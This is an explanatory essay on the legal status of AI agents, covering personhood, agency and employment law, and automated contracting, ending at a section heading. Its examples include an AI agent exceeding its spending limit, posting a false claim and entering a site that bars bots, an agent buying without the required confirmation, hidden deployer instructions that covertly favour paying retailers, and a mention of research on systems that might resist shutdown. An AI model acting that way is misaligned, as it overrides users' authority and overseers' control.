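# Legal and Institutional Categories for AI Agents: Liability, Authorisation, Identifiers and Registration

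## What is a legal person, and what else can an actor be in law?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions such as buying goods, posting online or running code without a person approving each step. Law, finance and computer security each sort actors into categories, most of which predate AI agents. Lawyers distinguish human beings, companies, employees and contractors. Banks deal with account holders, and system administrators deal with user accounts and automated programs. An actor's category matters because it determines who may do an act, whom the act binds, and who pays if it goes wrong.

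Several parties are involved when an AI agent acts. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds an AI agent on that model and offers it to customers or runs it in its own business. The user gives the AI agent its task, and the platform is the shop, website or payment service on which it acts. One firm can fill more than one of these roles. In a 2026 abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the economist Shruti Rajagopalan separates AI agents that one firm both builds and deploys from those with a different but known firm in each role. She puts AI agents with no identifiable developer or deployer in a further group.

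Suppose a baker lets an AI agent spend up to 5,000 dollars on supplies. Without the baker's approval, the AI agent orders 50,000 dollars of flour, publishes a false claim about a rival of the flour seller, and logs in to a wholesale site that bars bots. The flour dispute is mainly about whom the order binds. The false claim raises the question of who must compensate the rival for lost trade, and the login raises the question of whether the AI agent may use the site at all. A court can make the baker and the companies behind the software answer for these acts, but it cannot currently do the same with the AI agent. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) surveyed the law in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* and found that AI systems count as objects wherever lawmakers or courts have settled the point.

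### Natural and juristic persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Natural persons are human beings. Juristic persons, also called artificial or fictional persons, are all other legal persons, such as companies, universities and states. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law recognises natural persons, who exist independently of it, but creates juristic persons, which a legal act can also dissolve.

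Human beings also differ in legal standing. An infant can own a house, be a party to a contract that a guardian signs, and be the named claimant in a lawsuit. But she cannot sign the contract herself, and no court will convict her of a crime. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, whose work most writers on AI personhood now start from, calls the infant a passive legal person and an adult of sound mind an active one.

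The textbook definition gives doubtful results in some cases. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons because they cannot bear duties. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, points out that infants would fail that test too. A definition that requires only a right, and no duty, is too broad. Animal welfare statutes arguably give animals rights. Enslaved people in the American South before the Civil War could appeal a criminal conviction, but their owners could still buy and sell them, and few lawyers would say that the law of the time treated them as persons.

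### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents", much as property lawyers treat ownership. The passive incidents include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, freedom from being someone else's property, and standing to sue. The active ones are the competence to make contracts and similar arrangements without a representative, and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs. Legislatures can grant these incidents one at a time. Adults and companies hold most or all of them, and something that holds only a few may be a person for limited purposes. Some human beings, such as medieval outlaws, have been neither legal persons nor property, since they lost all legal protection but could not be owned.

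This view makes the boundary of legal personhood less clear, and Kurki admits that the older definition is easier to explain and apply. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping a simple test but tightening it, so that a person is whoever holds fundamental rights. Judges also like a clear line. In a 2015 chimpanzee case, a New York judge wrote that personhood has no "in-between" position. These objections concern the label more than what a court must decide. A judge deciding whether the flour seller may sue the AI agent by name needs a yes or no on that one incident, and can give it without deciding whether software could own a bakery.

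Most analyses of what makes up an incident start with Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist who complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. His scheme, which *Hohfeld on Rights* reproduces, pairs each legal position with the position that someone else must then hold.

| One side has | The other side has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a right | a duty | The flour seller has a right to the price, and the baker a duty to pay it. |
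| a privilege | no right | The baker is free to buy elsewhere, and the seller has no right that she stay. |
| a power | a liability | By accepting the seller's offer, the baker puts the seller under a duty to deliver. |
| an immunity | a disability | Once the sale stands, the seller cannot raise the price alone. |

"Liability" in this scheme means exposure to a change in one's legal position, which is wider than owing money. The third row matters most for AI agents. In agency law, a legal agent is a person who acts for another person or company, called the principal, with power to change the principal's legal position. By appointing a legal agent, the principal grants that power and accepts the matching liability, so if the legal agent signs a contract, the principal owes what it requires. Logically, whatever exercises such a power need not own anything or have any rights. Hohfeld's table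 cannot settle whether a given country's law lets software exercise one.

### Persons that are not human

Lawmakers have created non-human persons for about two thousand years. The earliest were Roman public bodies. A city was a *universitas*, which could own property and make contracts in its own name, so its officeholders did not have to take on its debts. In the Middle Ages, monks could not own property, so the monastery's fields needed another owner. Pope Innocent IV classed monasteries as fictional persons, which could hold assets but could not be excommunicated.

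The business company came later, with the English and Dutch East India Companies of 1600 and 1602, which both had joint stock. Historians still argue over whether their shareholders had limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose at most what they put in. Kurki cites scholars who date that rule to the 1850s or even the 1930s. If the later dates are right, companies were suing and owning property for centuries before their owners got the protection that people now think of as the point of having a company. This fits the bundle view, which predicts that a company can have some of these features without others. Constitutional rights are also separable, since American companies have held some of them since the 1880s and European companies typically lack them.

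Indian law treats Hindu temple deities as juristic persons. A deity can own property, owe money and go to court, with a human to represent it. In July 2018 a lawyer argued before the Supreme Court of India that a deity also had constitutional freedoms. Only one justice addressed the argument, and he rejected it because having particular legal rights did not give a deity constitutional ones. Rajagopalan lists the idol, the company and the waqf as non-human persons that have always acted through human officeholders. A waqf is an Islamic endowment that sets property aside for a religious or charitable purpose under a manager.

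New Zealand's Whanganui River shows how much drafting a grant of legal personhood takes. In the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, Parliament declared Te Awa Tupua, the river from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, call the Act the first legislation anywhere to do this for a river. A two-person office acts in the river's name. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one member, and a government minister nominates the other. The office is responsible for the river's liabilities, but its members are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their functions. Parliament also gave the river the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, but it left existing rights in the water as they were and did not give the river ownership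 of the water.

Alexander and colleagues maintain that in such cases the legal person is an organisation of human beings with duties towards the river. That is hard to reconcile with the New Zealand statute, which gives legal personality to the "living whole" itself. But the dispute may matter little in practice, since under either reading someone has to sign documents on the river's behalf.

Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that lawmakers have granted legal personality to serve practical government, never as a reward for moral worth. That seems right for cities, monasteries and companies, which each needed an owner of property that would outlast its members. It fits the Whanganui River less well, because Parliament passed the Act to settle Māori claims and record an apology from the Crown, and it wrote the river's "intrinsic values" into the text. Chesterman (2026), in *From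 Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes instrumental reasons, which concern convenience and accountability, from inherent reasons, which concern what an entity deserves. The Whanganui settlement drew on both. None of these grants of personality depended on the entity having a mind.

### Things that act without being persons

Law has also long dealt with things that cause harm, or even strike bargains, and that nobody regarded as persons. Until 1846, an object that caused a death in England was a deodand, forfeit to the Crown even if its owner was innocent. If a man killed with someone else's sword, the sword's owner lost it, and indictments for homicide had to state the weapon's value so that the Crown could collect. The dead man's family had no claim to the money. Old Scottish law, unlike English law, forfeited a headstrong horse that carried its rider over a cliff but spared a mill whose wheel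 had crushed a man, on the ground that a dead thing can commit no felony. Alexander and colleagues say that people sometimes thought such objects held evil spirits, and that the deodand gave them the status of a legal subject. If so, that status was very limited, since the object could be condemned but could not act in law.

Ships are a stranger case because courts still allow actions against them. Suppose a leased ship hits another vessel through the fault of the lessee's crew. The ship's owner didn't steer it or employ anyone aboard, and so isn't personally liable. The injured party can still ask an admiralty court to arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the damage. Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, against a thing. Leading American judges of the early nineteenth century described the vessel itself as the offender. Modern lawyers mostly see the action as a way to reach owners who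 are abroad or unknown, and Alexander and colleagues hold that it gives the ship no legal standing at all. They note that nobody thought the casks were responsible for anything in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828).

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses ships as a model for AI agents with no owner anyone can find, such as one that raises its own funds and pays its own server bills. The parallel only partly holds, because an arrested ship lies in a harbour and is worth money, while selling a copy of the baker's AI agent would probably raise very little. A claimant would therefore have to seek money from whatever account the agent spends from.

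The closest precedent for the baker is the Roman slave, and it is an uncomfortable one because the "thing" was a human being. Roman slaves traded routinely, and whatever they acquired belonged in law to their owners. *Serviles Personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) describes a tablet found in London that records a sale from the late first century AD. The buyer, Vegetus, was the slave of Montanus, who was himself a slave of the emperor. Vegetus bought a girl named Fortunata, with a warranty against defects.

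Many did so with a *peculium*, a fund that the owner let the slave manage as if it were the slave's own. A creditor who had dealt with the slave could sue the owner, but only up to the value of the fund. An older rule applied to wrongs the slave committed, and it let the owner either pay for the damage or hand over the slave. Handing over the baker's AI agent would be worthless to the supplier it slandered, because the baker could simply install the software again.

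In AD 222 Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus about almost exactly the flour seller's problem. Zwalve's *Callistus's Case* recounts that he had made a contract with a slave, whose owner refused to pay more than the *peculium* held, and that he wanted to know whether he could sue for the rest. Under Roman law, the owner owed more in two main situations, if he had ordered the transaction or to the extent that its proceeds had gone into his own affairs. If we treat the baker's 5,000 dollars as a *peculium*, the seller recovers 5,000 of the 50,000, plus the value of any extra flour the baker has already baked and sold.

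Kurki offers three scales for classifying such arrangements. They measure how far an AI system's assets and debts, its deals, and its responsibility for harm are separate from its owner's. Each scale runs from complete identity with the owner to complete independence, with a middle step in between. The slave's fund was at the middle step of the first scale because it was separate but the owner could take it back. AI agents today are at complete identity on all three scales, if Chesterman is right that the law treats software as an extension of its user, who is bound by its mistakes.

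Scholars disagree about how well the Roman arrangement worked. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, argue that it gave owners limited liability in practice and let them make contracts through someone else. Other historians reply that nobody knows how common it was, that slaves with several owners were often workers and not managers, and that the claim for proceeds meant the owner's liability was never strictly limited. The surviving evidence points mostly to small and medium-sized businesses. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci attribute the limited size partly to the difficulty of supervising the slave and partly to a shortage of credit, because lenders knew less than the people running a business about whether it could repay. The flour seller is in the lender's position, because it cannot know that the baker's limit was 5,000 dollars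 unless someone tells it.

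## Could an AI agent count as an employee, a contractor or a legal agent?

Courts sort the people a firm hires into employees and independent contractors. A baker's delivery driver is probably her employee, and the electrician who repairs her oven is probably a contractor. Whether someone is a legal agent is a separate question. The electrician can't commit the baker to anything, and so isn't her legal agent. A lawyer in private practice is usually a contractor too, but she is also her client's legal agent, because she can settle a case in the client's name.

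### How courts tell employees from contractors

Courts traditionally distinguish employees from contractors by who controls how the work is done. The main American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that judges often follow. It defines an employee as a worker whose employer has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. Having that right is enough, even if the employer never uses it. A contractor promises a result and chooses her own methods. Most jobs don't fit either description exactly, so judges also consider who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts, whether the pay is for time or for a finished job, and whether the worker has a business of her own.

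California and several other states use a stricter "ABC test" for wages and similar protections. The hiring business has to prove that the worker (A) is free from its control, (B) does work outside its usual business and (C) has an established trade of her own. If it fails to prove any one of these, the worker is an employee. The California Supreme Court adopted the test in *Dynamex* in 2018. In the court's examples, decorators who regularly work on a bakery's custom cakes are employees, but a plumber whom a shop calls in to fix a leak is not.

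The ABC test determines what a business owes the worker. When the worker injures a stranger, courts mostly go back to asking how much control the business has over the work. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, so it pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the driver hits a cyclist on his round, the bakery pays, however carefully it hired and trained him. If he hits the cyclist after taking the van to the beach for the weekend, it probably doesn't. A client usually pays nothing for a contractor's wrongs.

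Clients are sometimes liable for harm involving a contractor. A client who carelessly picks an incompetent contractor can be liable for that choice. Some duties stay with a business whoever does the work, such as a shop's duty to keep its floor safe for customers. Courts also hold clients liable for especially dangerous work, such as blasting. Ordering flour online isn't dangerous in that sense, but the rule on careless selection could easily apply to a firm that gives its bank details to an AI agent it has never tried out. The Restatement's version of that rule also covers careless training and supervision, and it applies only to foreseeable harm. That limit may matter a good deal for software whose mistakes are hard to predict.

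### Software on the payroll

A court could hold a firm liable for software as if it were an employee, without classifying it as one. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2020 for using an employer's liability for a worker as an analogy. The AI system would have no legal personality, and the people or companies behind it would be strictly liable for the harm it does. In the 2023 article *Employed Algorithms*, Mihailis Diamantis proposed that a company "employs" an algorithm if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and draws substantial benefit from it. The company would then be as liable for harm the algorithm causes as it would be for harm caused by a human employee.

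Diamantis's main reason for comparing AI agents to employees is that corporate liability rules date from a time when only humans could act for a company. A lender that replaces a loan officer with software may therefore escape liability it would have had for the officer's actions. This seems to me the best argument for the analogy, since a rejected borrower is no better off when a program turns her down than when a person does.

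The philosopher Matthew Oliver objected in 2021 that if liability depends on control, firms can avoid it by controlling their software less. The employment test partly answers this, because it depends on whether a firm has the right to control the work, not on whether it uses that right. But a firm may have no practical way to direct how a model works through a task, and Diamantis's test requires control as well as benefit.

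The rule that employers are liable only for acts within the scope of the job is harder to apply to AI agents. An employer isn't liable when an employee goes off on business of his own, which judges call a "frolic". In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer would never go on one outside science fiction. If she is right, everything an AI agent does falls within its job, and a firm would have wider liability for software than for people. Otherwise, courts need a way to decide when an AI agent has stopped working for its user. They ask whether a human employee meant to serve the employer at all, but it is unclear what evidence would show this for a program.

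Lawmakers can also reserve jobs for natural persons, as California's Assembly Bill 2148 (2026) does for some school jobs. An AI agent could not hold one of those jobs however closely it resembled an employee, and neither could a company that supplied one, because a company is a juristic person.

### What makes someone a legal agent

A person becomes a principal's legal agent when the principal shows that she wants that person to act on her behalf and under her control, and the person agrees. They need no written contract, and the legal agent need not be paid. The principal can give new instructions at any point and can end the arrangement by withdrawing the legal agent's authority.

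The legal agent then owes the principal several duties:

- Loyalty rules out secret commissions, helping the other side of a deal, competing with the principal and using her confidential information for anyone else.
- Care means the competence that is normal for such work, or more if the legal agent has special skills.
- Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given.
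- A duty to inform covers facts that the principal would want to know.

In return, the principal repays expenses and covers legal costs that arise from authorised acts. An agent who must follow instructions can still use judgment in interpreting them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands her an urgent document, says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. She pays 150 dollars for a courier when the post would have cost 75. She probably had the authority to do so, because a reasonable person in her place could have understood the instruction to allow it.

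A comment in the Restatement states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that "at present" leaves room for change and that the drafters cited a single article from 2000 in support. They left out earlier work that took the opposite view.

Scholars disagree about whether an AI agent could count as a legal agent. Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that a relationship with a bot would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law already expects legal agents to use discretion and sometimes to go against their instructions, so an AI agent that does so is nothing new. A compromise is to apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman argued in 2021 that this would fail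 in the cases that matter most, because a principal often isn't liable when a legal agent exceeds its authority, and the rules then assume that the legal agent can be held liable itself.

Desai and Riedl see consent as the basic obstacle, because software cannot legally consent to anything. I think an agent's duties are a bigger obstacle. A minor can be a legal agent and sign a contract that binds an adult principal, even though she could get out of a similar contract made for herself. A legislature could give software the same power, as Hohfeld's scheme allows. Giving software a duty of loyalty would be much harder, because a legal agent who takes a secret commission must hand it over to the principal, and an AI agent has no money to hand over.

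### Why the usual remedies work badly

Kolt leaves open whether agency law applies directly and uses it to describe what can go wrong. The main example is an instruction to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website within a few months, which Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, proposed as a test of AI. The user doesn't specify the website or products or limit the advertising, so the AI agent has to use its discretion.

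The user also can't easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant is good at retail, and afterwards she may see the profit without seeing how the AI agent made it. A human legal agent would have to tell her about anything important, but researchers have no reliable way to establish what a model "knows". Loyalty is a problem even if the AI agent has no interests of its own, since it could pass her business data to the company that built it, which might use the data for marketing or to train new models. AI agents can also create further AI agents to help them, whereas a human legal agent may generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

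Principals have traditionally managed such problems with pay, monitoring and sanctions, and Kolt finds weaknesses in all three. A sales commission has no effect on software that doesn't value money. Developers could perhaps train an AI agent to value its own money, but, as Oliver observed, that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Pay also doesn't fix incompetence, which Kolt thinks is behind many AI failures.

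AI agents are hard to monitor because they work fast and in large numbers, and because people delegate work that they lack the time or skill to check. Other AI systems can monitor them but may share the same faults. An AI agent is also hard to sanction because it has no savings or career to lose. The user can switch it off, but that may harm her business if it depends on the agent, and Kolt cites research on systems that might resist being switched off.

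The argument about pay and punishment is convincing for the software but much less so for the companies around it, which respond strongly to financial incentives. Kolt therefore suggests placing liability on whoever could have prevented the harm and can afford to repair it. The point about monitoring is weaker, as Kolt partly concedes. Software can keep a complete record of what it did, which few employees would accept, but it is hard to find someone who can read the whole record and act in time.

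### Whose agent is it?

Agency law works best when it is clear who the principal is. An AI agent usually has instructions from its deployer as well as its user, and the user never sees the deployer's instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a company could set up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the company. The user would think the agent was working only for her.

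Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, called such parties "shadow principals", including developers, platforms and advertisers. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, built a legal argument about developers on the term. An abstract in the University of San Diego's *LRC AI Speaker Series* (2026) describes their influence as persistent and extensive but also hidden and incomplete. A developer with this kind of influence doesn't fit the existing categories. It isn't the user's legal agent merely because it sold her a product, and it isn't an ordinary principal, since it doesn't choose the task. Courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing duties on developers that would protect users and third parties. Lee wants to adapt fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to cover developers.

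Human legal agents sometimes serve several principals too, but normally all of them know about it and agree. The user of a shopping agent can't agree to an arrangement that nobody has told her about. Requiring deployers to disclose commissions would solve much of this problem without anyone having to decide whether the software is a legal agent. It would not cover undocumented influences, such as a preference that a model picked up in training.

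Some divided loyalty is also desirable. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, points out that an AI agent loyal only to its user would carry out illegal orders. Developers' safety rules prevent some of that by overriding what the user wants. Similarly, human legal agents need only obey lawful instructions. It is hard to distinguish between rules that protect the public and rules that protect the deployer's profits, because both may be in the same hidden instructions.

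### Can software design do the same work?

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, accept that AI agents aren't legal agents and see little problem with that. They treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much of their argument relies on application programming interfaces, or APIs, the set formats in which one program asks another to do something. An AI agent buying a book has to send the seller's system a request with a product number, an address and payment details, and either the seller or the bank can refuse.

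Desai and Riedl's example is Marla, an absent-minded historian who asks an AI agent to buy references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, and the cheapest copy of one book now costs 24 million dollars. (Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011.) The AI agent tries to buy it, but the price is above Marla's credit limit, so the card company declines the payment without anyone having to threaten the AI agent with a lawsuit. They add that online shops can already verify a buyer's ability to pay better than a merchant could by asking a human agent, and that programmers can make software report to its user with little chance that it will do otherwise.

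This is a good answer to the wildest scenarios but a weaker one to ordinary mistakes, because a credit limit that stops the purchase of a 24-million-dollar book lets through almost everything else. Desai and Riedl mention a journalist whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for 31.43 dollars, including delivery, without asking first, although the company had designed it to ask before any significant purchase. They also discuss OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer and can carry out any command the user could type. Such a program gets around some of the barriers created by giving an AI agent only a few tools, though it still has to log in and pay.

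Desai and Riedl also do not think that current design solves the loyalty problem. Suppose Marla wants a record player for under 450 dollars, and her AI agent picks one for 350 when another shop has the same model for 300. The deployer may have earned a commission from the more expensive shop. OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 put the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. Desai and Riedl conclude that an AI agent that followed a deployer's hidden instructions in this way would legally be the deployer's agent, not the user's. They want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the usual training goals of being helpful, honest and harmless.

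So they agree with Lee about the problem more than the papers' titles suggest, but they differ on what the user gets. Desai and Riedl describe their proposal as soft law, meaning standards that the government does not directly enforce. If her human buyer had taken a secret commission, Marla could have sued for it. A training goal gives her no such claim, and she may never find out that the AI agent missed it.

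Congress could make some of the design compulsory. According to The Regulatory Review, the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would let consumer AI agents act only with documented permission that is limited in scope and that the user can withdraw. The agents would also have to keep records. This comes close to a principal's right of control, except that it has to be built into the program.

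### The company as the legal agent

Another solution is to treat the company that runs the software as the legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the user of a shopping service could be the principal and the service's provider her legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar result with the example of an invented literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch books to publishers. The software can't be the author's legal agent, and it can't be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent must be liable to the author and put her interests ahead of LitAI's. LitAI would therefore be the author's legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

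This solves the problem of money, since a company can pay damages. It also places the duties of loyalty and care on a party that can perform them. But parties can change many agency duties by contract, and a provider can use its terms of service to cap its liability or send disputes to arbitration. Whether the provider is a legal agent also depends on what it agreed to do. A firm that only licenses software to the baker has a good argument that it sold her a tool.

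An American court has let a related theory go forward, that a company supplying hiring software can be an agent of the employers who use it. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday* he alleged that the software had screened him out because of his race, age and disabilities. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that Workday could be such an agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join.

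Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Both interpret the word "agent" in particular statutes, so they don't directly settle who can sign a contract or who is liable for a false post. The agent in Judge Lin's reasoning is Workday, a company with assets, so she didn't have to find that the software had consented to anything. The theory could still matter well beyond hiring, because it depends on the job that a customer has handed over, and a vendor can't avoid liability by pointing out that a program did the work.

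### The baker's agent

If the baker's AI agent were a human being, it would probably be her employee, because she can tell it what to buy and how, and can stop it at any time. It would fail every part of the ABC test, since it works under her instructions, buys ingredients for her usual business and has no trade of its own. But the test exists to protect workers' wages, and here there is no worker to protect, so the label could be useful only for deciding who pays outsiders.

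Even for that purpose, the baker may be the wrong employer, because the deployer supplied the software, wrote its hidden instructions and can quickly change how it behaves. The AI agent may be more like a temporary worker whom a staffing agency sends to the bakery. When such a worker injures someone, courts ask whether the agency or the bakery had the right to control the act that caused the harm, and sometimes hold both liable.

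If the AI agent is like an employee, the baker has to pay the flour seller's rival for the false claim even if she did nothing wrong, provided that the post was part of buying supplies. That is doubtful, because the claim helped the flour seller and didn't obviously help the bakery. If the deployer had a revenue deal with the flour seller, the post would look much more like part of the deployer's business. If the AI agent is like a contractor, the rival has to show that the baker was careless, perhaps because she gave a purchasing program access to her social media accounts for no reason. Claims against the deployer may also rest on product liability, which doesn't depend on either label.

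When it bought the flour, the AI agent broke the duty of obedience by spending ten times its limit. A human legal agent would owe the baker for the loss, but the AI agent can't pay. To recover the loss from the deployer, she would have to show that the deployer had taken on the duty. The interface controls that Desai and Riedl describe would have helped if she had put the limit on a payment card, but not if the seller delivered the flour first and sent an invoice later. The seller's claim for $50,000 depends partly on what the baker led it to believe about the AI agent's authority.

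## When is someone bound by a deal an AI agent makes?

A contract forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. Courts go by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person, so nobody has to be thinking about the deal at the moment it forms. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning applied this to a car park's ticket machine. The owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting money in. In 2007 another English court considered software that let brokers take out insurance policies automatically, under criteria the insurers had set in advance. The court held that a policy could bind an insurer before the insurer knew the policy existed.

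The baker would therefore have a weak case if she argued that no human approved the flour order. She would do better to argue that the order wasn't hers, because she had set the AI agent a limit of 5,000 dollars and it spent 50,000.

### Electronic agents in American statutes

The main American statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000.

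Both statutes use the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't a legal agent. The Uniform Act's drafters called it a "tool" of the person who uses it.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The Act's drafters explained that the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, for example when a shopper clicks a button that she has reason to know will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. Massachusetts enacted these rules as section 14 of its version of the Act.

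Section 14 doesn't determine whose contract it is. Under section 9, an order belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person", which includes the acts of her electronic agent. The drafters' example is a computer programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within certain parameters. The flour order fell outside the baker's parameters, so the example doesn't settle her case. The drafters assumed that software could act only within its programming. But they foresaw that AI might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to adapt.

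The E-SIGN Act has a similar gap. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this condition as letting courts decide when attribution is appropriate.

Section 10 of the Uniform Act helps people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A shop can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen. If a buyer's own software makes the error, this rule doesn't apply, and the general law of mistake usually governs.

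Section 10 also covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other would have caught the error by following it but didn't, the party who followed it can cancel. Suppose the baker and the flour seller had agreed that the seller would phone her about any order above 5,000 dollars. If the seller shipped such an order without calling, she could probably cancel.

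### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. Unlike the 1999 Act, it expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as most AI agents can.

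Article 5 protects automated contracts much as section 14 does. Article 7 attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to decide. The guide's suggested factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution, so the flour order would almost certainly be attributed to the baker.

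Even if an order is attributed to the baker, she may not have to honour it. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output, but it offers legislatures an exception in the optional article 8. Under article 8, the seller can't rely on an order if the baker could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing contract law was enough and worried about interfering with it.

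Businesses can also agree on their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms they could use. The European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

### Authority and its limits

Agency law could protect the baker better than these statutes do, because a principal can often escape a deal that her legal agent had no authority to make. That defence doesn't fit a mere tool, which has no authority to exceed. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit still expects American courts to apply the usual rules on authority to AI agents, by asking whether the person or company behind the software authorised what it did.

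A legal agent has actual authority when the principal has communicated, expressly or by implication, that it may act. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that an AI agent's express authority could come from a command or a permission setting. Implied authority could come from a user repeatedly letting the software do a certain kind of task. The baker set an express limit, so the AI agent had no actual authority to spend 50,000 dollars. If she had only told it to "keep us stocked for the holidays", courts could ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood the instruction, as in the courier example.

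Apparent authority exists when something the buyer said or did leads a seller to reasonably believe that the buyer's representative has authority. The representative's own assurances don't count, so the baker wouldn't be bound just because the AI agent told the seller that it could spend 60,000 dollars. It would matter more if she had opened a trade account, connected the AI agent to it and paid for its earlier orders without complaint. A limit that she never told the seller about wouldn't then protect her, provided that the seller's belief was still reasonable for an order of that size.

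If a human agent makes a purchase with neither actual nor apparent authority, the seller can usually sue the agent for wrongly implying that she had authority. An AI agent can't be sued, so the seller would bear the loss unless the deployer were liable. This gives courts a reason to find apparent authority more readily when the agent is software.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal, which means approving it afterwards, either expressly or by knowingly keeping the benefits. Ratification covers the whole transaction, so the baker can't enforce the tenth of the order she wanted and reject the rest. She must also know the important facts first. If her staff bake with the new flour before she learns of the order, she may owe the value of what they used without having ratified the deal.

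### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within the 90 days, and received no refund.

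In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

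The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that requires carelessness, and did not find that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Business Law Today also notes that a tribunal, not a court, made the ruling. Still, a court seems unlikely to let a company deny responsibility for a chatbot that it put on its website to answer customers.

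The amount a claimant can recover depends on the basis of the claim. Damages for misrepresentation put the victim in the position he would have been in without the false statement. If the flour seller could show only that the baker had carelessly let her software give the false impression that it had authority, the seller could recover wasted delivery costs and any fall in the flour's value, but not the profit it expected from the sale.

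### Quoine v. B2C2

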